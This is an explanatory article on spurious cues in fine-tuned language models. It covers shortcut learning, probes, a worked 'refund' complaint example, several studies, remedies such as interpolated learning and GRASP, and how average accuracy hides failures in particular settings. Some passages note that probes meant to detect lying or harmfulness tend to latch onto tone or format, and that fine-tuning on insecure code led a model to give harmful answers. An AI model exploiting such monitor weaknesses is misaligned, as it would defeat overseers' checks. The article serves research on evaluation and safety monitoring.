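# Spurious cues in language models and the averages that hide them

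## What does it mean for a language model to learn the wrong cue?

A language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers adapt these models to particular jobs, such as sorting a company's mail, by training them further on examples labeled with the right answers. Sometimes the adapted model reaches those answers by relying on a feature that its designers never meant it to use. This works on the training examples because the feature accompanies the right answers there, but the model fails on cases where the two do not occur together.

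The *intended signal* is the property that the designers want the answer to depend on. It is usually a property of the input, such as whether a customer is complaining, but in some experiments it is a property of the model's internal state. A *spurious cue* is a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Most of its examples come from image recognition. One network recognised cows on grassland but missed them elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia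 because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

### Fine-tuning, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list from it. These numbers, called *activations*, depend on the text. The parameters that govern the computation stay fixed after training.

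*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. For each example, the procedure compares the model's answer with the right one and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right one more likely. The procedure does not specify why that answer is right. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, the updates therefore cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes the task learnable from the part that happens to accompany it, and the model learns both.

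A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read off some property of the text or of the model's state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced a version in which each layer gets its own linear classifier, which computes weighted sums of the activations. Training these probes doesn't change the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. Researchers have to intervene on the model to measure use, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can itself pick up a spurious cue.

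### The "refund" example

An invented example will serve from here on. A shop fine-tunes a model to recognise complaints among customer messages. Nearly every complaint in the training data contains the word "refund", and hardly any other message does. Two yes-or-no properties, being a complaint and containing "refund", give four kinds of message:

| | Contains "refund" | Does not contain "refund" |
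|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | "The kettle arrived broken. I want a refund." | "The kettle arrived broken and nobody answers my emails." |
| **Not a complaint** | "Thank you for the quick refund." | "What time do you open on Sunday?" |

The top left and bottom right cells hold *agreeing cases*, in which the word's presence or absence points to the right answer. The top right and bottom left cells hold *conflicting cases*, in which it points to the wrong answer.

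Suppose the training data comes from the two agreeing cells only. Let *c* = 1 for a complaint and *r* = 1 for a message with "refund", and let each be 0 otherwise. The right answer is *c*. A model could learn the complaint rule, "answer *c*", or the keyword rule, "answer *r*". Both rules have zero training error because *r* = *c* in every training message. Even a million more messages from the same two cells would not favor one rule over the other, since that requires a message where *r* and *c* differ.

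Researchers build this grid deliberately. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the training passages are Spanish computer code and English prose, and the test passages are Spanish prose and English code. This lets researchers measure which of the two features, language or text type, a model follows. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used data closely resembling the "refund" data. In their training set of restaurant reviews, the word "ambiance" was associated with sentiment scores of 3 and 4, and in their test set they inverted the relationship.

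The mix of agreeing and conflicting cases often varies with the source of the text. A *setting* is one condition under which researchers measure accuracy separately, such as a topic, a layer or a prompt template (the fixed wording placed around each input). The complaints model might serve both a shop and a tax office. "Refund" might appear mostly in complaints in the shop's mail, but mostly in routine questions about tax refunds in the tax office's mail. A model with the keyword rule would then do well on the shop's mail and badly on the tax office's, and its average accuracy over both settings can hide the failure.

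### Why an ordinary test misses the cue

Developers normally set aside a random part of their examples before training and measure the model's accuracy on this held-out data afterwards. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, because the held-out ones are new to it. But the held-out messages come from the same source as the training messages, so "refund" accompanies complaints there too, and a model that uses the keyword rule still scores well.

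Suppose the shop collects 1,200 messages, half of them complaints, and holds out 200 for testing. If 2% of the messages are conflicting cases, about four of those 200 will be conflicting. A model that follows the complaint rule perfectly scores 100%, and a model that has learned only the keyword scores about 98%. Few developers would investigate a shortfall of four messages in 200, and most would put it down to mislabelled data or hard cases.

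Geirhos and colleagues showed the same thing in a toy task, training a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere, which showed that it had learned location. The researchers point out that no test on similarly arranged images could have shown which of the three rules it had learned. They also doubt that larger datasets would help, because a large dataset can have the same systematic pattern as a small one.

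### Early findings in language models

Niven and Kao (2019) reported an early and much-cited case of a language model learning the wrong cue in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In the task they studied, a model receives a claim and a reason and has to choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. After fine-tuning, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77% in its best run, three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied.

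Niven and Kao looked for words that appeared in only one of the two warrants and counted how often that warrant was correct. The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in just one warrant in 64% of all items, and choosing that warrant gave the right answer in 61% of those. In the test portion alone the figure was only 52%, so "not" can only have been one cue among several. Next they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, so there was no argument to understand. Its best run still reached 71%. They explained the six-point gap between this and BERT's best score on the full input by adding the gains from restoring the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). That explanation is shaky because it relies on the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the median scores fell when either part was restored.

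Their final test is much stronger. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which made the other warrant the right one. Each cue word now appeared with the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this mirrored set and never exceeded 53%. A model that responds only to the warrants chooses the same warrant in both versions, so it gets exactly one of them right. Steady reliance on cue words would therefore produce a score of 50%, as would guessing.

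*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) tested whether models still learn spurious cues from very few examples, since a large training set gives a model many chances to find one. "Prompt-based" here means fine-tuned on examples rewritten as fill-in-the-blank text, which changes the model's parameters. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) distinguishes this from placing worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label. Rewriting a task in words does not guarantee that the words guide the learning. Webson and Pavlick found that models learned about as fast when the text around each example was a remark on boiling bonito flakes as when it described the task.

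The main task was natural language inference, which means judging whether a first sentence entails a second. Sentences that share most of their words often do entail each other, so a model can learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. "The president was advised by the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president", but "The president advised the doctor" does not, though its words are nearly the same. On HANS, a test set of such pairs, the model was right in 98.7% of the cases where entailment held and in 7.4% of those where it did not. Guessing would have given 50% in both. The 7.4% is so far below chance that something must have been pushing the model towards the wrong answer. A habit of answering "entailment" to everything would produce the same two numbers, but the model also scored about 70% on most of an ordinary test set with three possible labels, which it could not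 have done by always giving the same answer. On a test of everyday cause and effect, however, Kavumba and colleagues found no reliance on telltale words in the answer options when they trained the model on 32 examples or fewer.

The problem persists in newer models, including agents that learn by trial and reward, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) documents.

### Telling a spurious cue from other explanations

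The four cells of the grid help to separate the many reasons a model can fail. The percentages below, invented like the example, show the accuracy to expect from five different models.

| Model | Complaint, "refund" | Complaint, no "refund" | Other message, "refund" | Other message, no "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the complaint rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the keyword rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
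| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always answers "complaint" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the complaint rule, with random slips | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A model that simply lacks the skill appears to guess or gives the same answer to everything. Random error lowers accuracy by about the same amount in every group of cases, whereas a spurious cue causes failures exactly where the cue conflicts with the right answer. Even a handful of conflicting cases can be informative if someone separates them from the rest. A model that errs at random on one message in ten would get four out of four wrong only once in 10,000 tries.

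A model that lacks skill can still appear to rely on a spurious cue if the cases that conflict with the cue are also harder or stranger than those that agree with it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share many words but the first does not entail the second. RoBERTa-large, this time fine-tuned on the full training set, got 56.2% of the HANS pairs right but 93.6% of the pairs taken from the same collection as its training data. The HANS pairs contain constructions that are rare in that collection, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". Unfamiliar grammar may therefore explain some of the drop on HANS, and the same caution applies to the size of the gap that Kavumba and colleagues measured.

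A cue can also be present in the data without a given model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked at examples where the right answer contradicts a suspected cue, like the thank-you messages in the "refund" grid. They then edited the cue out of the text and recorded whether the model's prediction changed. BERT depended on several features associated with contradiction between sentences, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, did not.

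The hardest distinction is between a spurious cue and a legitimate one. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. On this view, a correlated feature is spurious if changing it doesn't change the correct answer. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) collects several competing definitions. The strictest, from *Competency Problems* (2021), rests on the assumption that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the answer by itself, so even "amazing" would be suspect.

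Joshi and colleagues describe a feature using two probabilities. Its *probability of necessity* is the chance that the right answer would change if something else replaced the feature. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the words around it, and goes wrong only by treating it as decisive. In Niven and Kao's case too, "not" affected what each warrant meant, but its presence alone did not make a warrant correct.

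"Refund" is more like the director's name, because deleting it from an angry message about a broken kettle leaves a complaint, and adding it to a thank-you note does not create one. Judging this requires knowing what a complaint is. Eisenstein argues that, in general, no statistic computed from the training data can identify the spurious cues without knowledge of the task.

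## Why does training favour a surface cue, and what changes that?

Training lowers a model's *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the right ones. When the keyword rule and the complaint rule agree on every training example, they have the same loss, so which one the model learns depends on which feature is easier to learn with that training method. The keyword is often easier because "refund" looks the same in every message, while complaints take many forms.

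### How the easier feature wins

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each message. The first is *m* for a complaint and −*m* for anything else. The second is *k* if the message contains "refund" and −*k* if it doesn't. The sizes *m* and *k* represent how clearly each feature shows up in the input. The classifier multiplies the first number by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, and answers "complaint" if the sum is positive. In the agreeing cases, the sum is *am* + *bk* for every complaint and −(*am* + *bk*) for every other message. If the training data contains only agreeing cases, all pairs of weights with the same *am* + *bk* therefore have the same loss.

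Training changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. If both weights start at zero, *a* stays proportional to *m*, and *b* to *k*. When the cues conflict, as in a complaint without "refund", the sum is *am* − *bk*, which is proportional to *m*² − *k*². If *k* is twice *m*, the keyword counts four times as much as the complaint, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Further training on the same data makes the classifier more confident in that answer but never changes it.

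Real training data usually contains some conflicting cases, but these favour the complaint rule only weakly, because training normally minimises the average loss over all examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) links spurious cues to this averaging, since a model can lower the average by using a feature that works most of the time. The keyword rule already gets all but 20 of the shop's 1,000 training messages right. The model could get those 20 right by learning what a complaint is, but it could also memorise them one by one.

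In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) tracked when ordinary training fits the examples that follow the usual pattern and when it fits those that break it. On two datasets, accuracy on the training examples that broke the pattern became high only towards the end of training.

Which feature is easier also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, prompts containing 16 labelled examples. Two features fitted the labels equally well, such as whether a review was positive and whether it ended in an exclamation mark. The researchers then tested the models on reviews where the two features disagreed. The models generally followed sentiment, although punctuation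 is far simpler to describe.

Natural language inference gave a different result. When word overlap and entailment implied different answers, the original GPT-3 followed overlap in 69.5% of cases, while a later version that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions did so in 39.2%. Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so these tendencies must come from earlier training. Training therefore does not automatically favour a surface cue over meaning.

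### Measuring which feature wins

The earlier experiment with Spanish code and English prose is one contest in a 2026 study of *feature strength*. The study covers 37 yes-or-no properties of text, ranging from capital letters and planted words to sycophancy and lying. These form 666 pairs, and the researcher could build the four-cell grid for 663 of them. Each grid allows two contests because training can use either pair of opposite cells, which in the earlier experiment means either Spanish code against English prose or English code against Spanish prose. In each of the resulting 1,326 contests, the researcher tested the classifier on the two cells left out of training.

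Language models wrote most of the passages, and another language model checked that each had the intended combination of features. Both classes covered the same topics, so a passage's topic could not indicate its class. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in three ways. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole model to answer X or Y after reading a passage. One probe used the unmodified model's activations averaged over the passage, and a second used its activations at the last token before the answer.

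To score a contest between features A and B, let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives to the answer that follows A, and 1 − *p* the probability of the answer that follows B. The *log-odds* towards A are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

They are zero when the classifier is undecided, about 3 when *p* is 95%, and negative when the classifier leans towards B. The unit is the nat. With *L*₁ and *L*₂ as the average log-odds in the two test cells, the *feature difference* is

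*D*(A, B) = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2.

The researcher then looked for a single number *s* for each feature, its strength, such that

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

Feature strengths work like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A feature with strength 9 should beat one with strength 4 by about 5 nats, and adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change that prediction.

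To test the scores, the researcher left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the missing result. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probing. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probing. The features also formed a consistent order. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probing. Passage length could have been a third cue, because the researcher had matched it only in the test cells, but it predicted the winner at a rate of 0.53, close to chance.

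Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the use of "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits), were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to catch a model lying will therefore probably learn tone or format if the lies in its training data also differ from the truthful passages in those ways.

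Making the weak feature more blatant helped only a little. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the researcher made every sentence of an unemotional passage false, claiming for example that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier still sorted the passage by tone, at 5.6 nats. Across all such tests, exaggerating the losing feature moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats on average and probes by about 0.22. Clear wins were often 5 to 20 nats wide, so exaggeration was enough to reverse close contests in fine-tuned models but almost none in probes.

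#### Why probes and fine-tuned models disagree

For probes, strength was close to a measure of how far a feature moves the averaged activations. The calculation above predicts this if *m* and *k* are the sizes of the two movements. Activations are long lists of numbers, so each feature moves them along a direction, by **d**(A) or **d**(B). A probe that trains on two opposite cells points roughly along **d**(A) + **d**(B), the difference between the averages of its two classes. In a conflicting case, A pushes the activations one way and B the other, so the score is proportional to

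(**d**(A) + **d**(B)) · (**d**(A) − **d**(B)) = |**d**(A)|² − |**d**(B)|².

The feature with the larger movement wins. The relation is approximate because features do not combine exactly by addition.

Fine-tuned models followed this pattern less closely. A single planted word or random string hardly changes the average activation over a passage, yet fine-tuned models picked up such marks much more readily than expected from the activations. The ranking of cues by strength in the activations and the ranking by strength in the fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A developer therefore cannot safely use a probe to predict which cue a fine-tuned model will follow.

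The results also varied by layer. Language was a strong feature for probes on the early layers and especially the late ones, but much weaker in the middle. Whether a text argues for a position was a stronger feature in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. The safety-related features mostly ranked near the bottom at every depth.

#### Limits of the strength score

A single number per feature cannot fully predict which feature a classifier will use, because the answer can depend on which pair of opposite cells it trains on. After training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model sorted by mood. After training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it sorted by confidence. The researcher could not explain when such reversals happen.

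The feature difference is also an average of two test cells, whose values differed by a median of 1.3 nats and a mean of 1.8. An average of 2 nats could come from 2 in both cells, or from 5 in one and −1 in the other. With 5 and −1, the classifier follows A in the first cell and B in the second. A classifier that always answers X also appears to follow A in one cell and B in the other, so its two scores cancel and their average looks like that of an undecided classifier. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features produced a classifier that always gave the same answer.

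A human designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, while AI tools did most of the execution. The human checks mainly involved reading the results to see if they made sense and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers. They did not include a detailed code review. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about the generated passages.

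The order of features was similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, so it is probably not peculiar to Qwen3-1.7B. If all the models read the same passages, however, this similarity does not rule out a fault in those passages.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A cue can be less visible than a keyword or a change of language. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the grammatical pattern of a sentence, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. They took pairs of related things from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, sorted them by relation, such as country, occupation or genre, and gave each relation its own pattern. A country prompt might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply "France". The wording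 was deliberately vague to avoid revealing the subject area.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 such examples. They then tested the same pairs in their relation's usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area, such as a country pair in a genre sentence. They also kept the pattern but changed the words, using either antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy in percent, first with the usual pattern and then with the pattern from another area.

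| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Opposite meanings | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 → 42 | 90 → 41 | 24 → 25 |
| 7 billion | 92 → 51 | 90 → 49 | 22 → 27 |
| 13 billion | 94 → 40 | 93 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

With the original wording, accuracy dropped by 41 to 54 points when the sentence pattern came from another area. Reversing the meaning of the words within the usual pattern made almost no difference. Both results suggest the models relied more on the prompt's form than on its meaning.

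The random-word results complicate this explanation. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to trigger the answer, accuracy should have stayed high in that column too, but it fell to between 13% and 24%. Shaib and colleagues open with a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", though at these rates such answers are the exception. The models probably relied on the pattern together with reasonably fluent wording.

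The vague wording also makes the drop harder to interpret. Paris has a "fundamental association" with many things, and the wording doesn't specify that the prompt is about countries. In this dataset, the sentence pattern is the best available sign of which relation is meant. A model that does worse when a country pair appears in a genre sentence may be sensibly applying what it learned in training, so part of the drop may not reflect a spurious cue in the strict sense.

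The researchers also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with others. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 69% and 36%. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered it correctly in its original wording. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close variant for many reasons, so some of the gap comes from how the patterns were sorted.

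Shaib and colleagues say they do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on the dataset, so their explanation of the model's results is speculative. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

Larger models did no better in the fine-tuning experiment. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that stronger spurious correlations in the training data made models worse at recalling facts about people, and that increasing model size within the range of 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. In the feature-strength study, however, models with 27 billion parameters picked up all the safety-related features more readily during fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all. Size may therefore make some intended signals easier to learn, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the data.

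### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which feature to use. In the feature-strength study, the researcher added an instruction to the prompt, for example to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else, and compared it with a neutral prompt of the same form. With fine-tuning, the instruction moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of feature pair and named feature. It usually helped when the classifier had been favouring the other feature, which is when a developer would need it. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, though they had little to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even for lying.

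Probe results barely changed, although the model read the instruction before the passage and could have taken it into account. The researcher concludes that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage. A developer who wants a probe to detect lying therefore has to fix the training data or read the activations from a different place, because a better description of the task will not help much.

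Instructions can also fail when a model strongly favours another feature. Si and colleagues tested instructions on GPT-3 with examples that fitted two features equally well. On tasks other than sentiment, with an instruction, the instruction-tuned version followed the standard task in 71.3% of the cases where the features conflicted, up from 59.1% without one. The original version hardly changed, from 39.5% to 41.1%. When told to classify by punctuation instead of sentiment, even the instruction-tuned version kept following sentiment, despite examples that contradicted the sentiment rule. These tests changed only the prompt and used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how well instructions would work when fine-tuning a current model.

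*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) takes the opposite approach and names the spurious cue during training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the restaurant reviews described earlier, in which mentions of "ambiance" went with high sentiment scores. During fine-tuning, they added an instruction to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the association, so training builds less of it into the parameters. On test reviews with the association reversed, the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue.

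Both approaches require only a change of wording, but the developer has to be able to describe the intended feature or have already found the cue, depending on which one the instruction names. Choosing the best of several instructions also requires a test set with conflicting cases, and anyone who has such cases could add some of them to the training data instead.

### Adding conflicting cases

Conflicting cases with the right labels address the cause directly. In the feature-strength study, their effect depended on their number and hardly on their share of the data. This is surprising because training minimises an average. A likely reason is that examples the model already gets right with high confidence contribute little to further updates, so the conflicting ones have most of the influence. This would mean that a developer with ten times as much data does not need ten times as many conflicting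 cases.

Training on only one kind of conflict between the cue and the intended feature is less reliable. When the researcher trained classifiers on three of the four cells, nearly every pair moved towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, but the classifiers got the held-out fourth cell right in only 69% of cases. They failed consistently when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

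The "refund" grid shows why three cells may not be enough. Suppose the shop adds complaints without the keyword to its training data but no thank-you messages with it. The complaint rule fits all three cells. So does the rule "answer 'complaint' if the message complains or contains 'refund'", which mislabels every thank-you message that contains "refund".

#### Interpolated learning

Sometimes the data already contain conflicting cases, but nobody has marked them. Korakakis and colleagues developed *interpolated learning* to find these cases and increase their influence. They first train a small, weak model in the ordinary way. Such a model tends to learn only the easiest pattern, so they treat the training examples it gets wrong as the minority, where the cue probably fails, and the rest as the majority.

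The main model then trains on altered versions of the majority examples. For each one, the method picks a random minority example with the same label and mixes their final-layer activations:

*z* = (1 − λ) *f*(majority example) + λ *f*(minority example).

Here *f* stands for the activations, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half. In the shop's case, the method would mix a complaint that contains "refund" with one that doesn't. The label stays "complaint", but the trace of the keyword is weaker, so the model has to rely more on what the two messages share.

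The researchers tested BERT on several tasks. The table below lists accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs. The two minority rows cover examples for which the usual cue does not hold.

| Test | Ordinary training | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference, ordinary test set | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Natural language inference, HANS | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Toxic comments, all | 85.2 | 84.7 |
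| Toxic comments, minority | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Abusive tweets, all | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| Abusive tweets, minority | 35.6 | 61.2 |

The gains on difficult cases were large, and the loss of overall accuracy was small except on the abusive tweets. Training on the inference task took five hours instead of four, while one competing method took 39 hours. Larger models, including GPT-2 and T5-3B (about 3 billion parameters), also improved, with average gains of between 5.4 and 6.7 points across five difficult test sets.

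The method cannot help if the training data contains no conflicting cases, because a weak model that learned the keyword rule would make no errors and the method would have nothing to mix in. Mislabelled examples are another likely problem, because the weak model gets those wrong too and the method treats them as minority examples. Mislabelling 5% of the training data reduced accuracy on the ordinary inference test from 84.6% to 64.8% with interpolated learning, and from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training. The second drop is surprisingly large for so few errors, so the comparison is worth repeating independently.

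Korakakis and colleagues also claim that their method leaves less of the cue in the model's activations, but the evidence is thin. Their measure of how easily a probe can extract word overlap fell from 2.9 to 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. The model may do better on minority examples mainly because it uses the cue less, even though the information is still available. The researchers tested only English language-understanding tasks and did not check whether the method damages other things the model has learned.

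### Changing the training procedure

Developers can also choose a different kind of training signal. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh and colleagues compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate right answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. A spurious pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training data.

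The researchers created these patterns in two ways. In the first, the right answers contained something irrelevant that the wrong ones lacked, such as a date in answers about a document, so a model could learn to insert dates. In the second, the training data covered too narrow a range. If the right answer to every maths problem in the data is between 1 and 5, a model can learn to guess a number in that range.

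A higher share of spurious data often reduced accuracy, but not always. DPO and KTO held up comparatively well in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend on context. The lack of a consistent winner fits a smaller comparison in the feature-strength study, where DPO and supervised fine-tuning led models to follow the same feature in the clear-cut pairs it tested. A worse answer is informative only if it differs from the better one in the intended way. If every better answer has a date and no worse answer does, training on the comparison also teaches the model to favour dates.

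Many remedies also require someone to specify the cue beforehand. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises work on reward models for this. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and can favour long, neatly formatted or confident ones. Training on those scores can amplify the bias in the language model.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP that looks for the cue in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. It has three steps:

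1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change to each of its weight matrices, the tables of parameters that transform the activations.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change. It consists of an input direction *v*, which the matrix responds to, and an output direction *u*, which it produces in response.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the original. At every step, replace the proposed update *g* with *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*)*uv*ᵀ, which removes the part that lies along the pattern.

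GRASP relies on two assumptions. The first is that a spurious cue pushes every update in the same direction, while a complex task pushes updates in many directions. The second is that the cue produces the larger updates, because the original model had not associated it with the task. GRASP prevents new reliance on the cue but does not remove what the original model had already learned about it.

The tests of GRASP also covered cues broader than keywords. Fine-tuning on insecure code had led a 32-billion-parameter model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP removed this effect completely and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. In a much smaller model, it reduced a similar effect of bad medical advice by a factor of about five. Fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users had shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics,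 and GRASP more than halved the shift.

GRASP requires a second round of fine-tuning and depends heavily on its assumptions. Every change to a matrix has a strongest pattern, whether or not a spurious cue produced it. For a task as narrow as recognising complaints, that pattern could be the intended signal, and removing it would damage the skill the shop wanted. The mathematical guarantee is no longer useful in such cases, so the researchers suggest that someone who knows the task inspect the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

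## How can an average accuracy hide two opposite results?

Developers will use these remedies only if they notice a problem, and an average accuracy may hide it. Suppose the complaints model now sorts mail for six shops and four tax offices, each of which counts as a setting, and a tester scores 200 messages from each. The keyword rule gives the right answer for 98% of each shop's messages but only 2% of each tax office's, where "refund" appears mostly in routine questions. A model with that rule gets 1,192 of the 2,000 messages right, or 59.6%.

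A second model that responds to the complaint itself but often misjudges it could have the same average by scoring 59.6% in all ten settings. The two models would need different repairs. The second model would have to improve at the task everywhere. The keyword model is so consistent that reversing its answers in the tax offices would raise its accuracy there to 98%, whereas reversing the second model's answers would lower its accuracy to 40.4%.

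### How the mix of settings changes the average

Let *w* be the share of settings in which the cue mostly agrees with the right answer, *a*₁ the accuracy there and *a*₂ the accuracy in the other settings. The mean is

*ā* = *wa*₁ + (1 − *w*)*a*₂.

The keyword model's mean accuracy is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 2 = 59.6%. If the tester replaces three of the tax offices with shops, *w* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the mean rises to 88.4%, although the model hasn't changed. Depending on the mix, its mean can be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

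If nine-tenths of the mail comes from shops, the model will still sort 88.4% of all the mail correctly. But that figure is a very poor guide to its accuracy on mail from the remaining tax office, or from any new client whose mail differs from a shop's.

A tester could instead take equal numbers of messages from the four cells of the "refund" grid. The keyword model would then score 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing or always answering "complaint". Balancing the cells removes the advantage the cue gave the model, but the tester still has to look at the cells separately to find out why the score is low.

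### Measuring the spread between settings

The variance between settings distinguishes the keyword model from the weak reader. The keyword model's accuracy in a shop is (1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) above the mean, and its accuracy in a tax office is *w*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the share of settings gives

*w*(1 − *w*)²(*a*₁ − *a*₂)² + (1 − *w*)*w*²(*a*₁ − *a*₂)² = *w*(1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

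With six shops and four tax offices, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.96², or about 0.221, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47, or 47 percentage points. The weak reader's standard deviation is zero, apart from chance variation in the messages.

The error bar on the overall average doesn't show this difference. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the variance of all 2,000 scores is 0.596 × 0.404 = 0.241 for both models. The law of total variance, which MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates with the exam scores of a class divided into sections, splits this into the average variance within settings and the variance between their averages. These two parts are 0.020 and 0.221 for the keyword model, and 0.241 and 0 for the weak reader. Because the totals are equal, the usual formula gives both overall averages the same *standard error* (the typical distance between a measured accuracy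 and the true one), which is 1.1 points.

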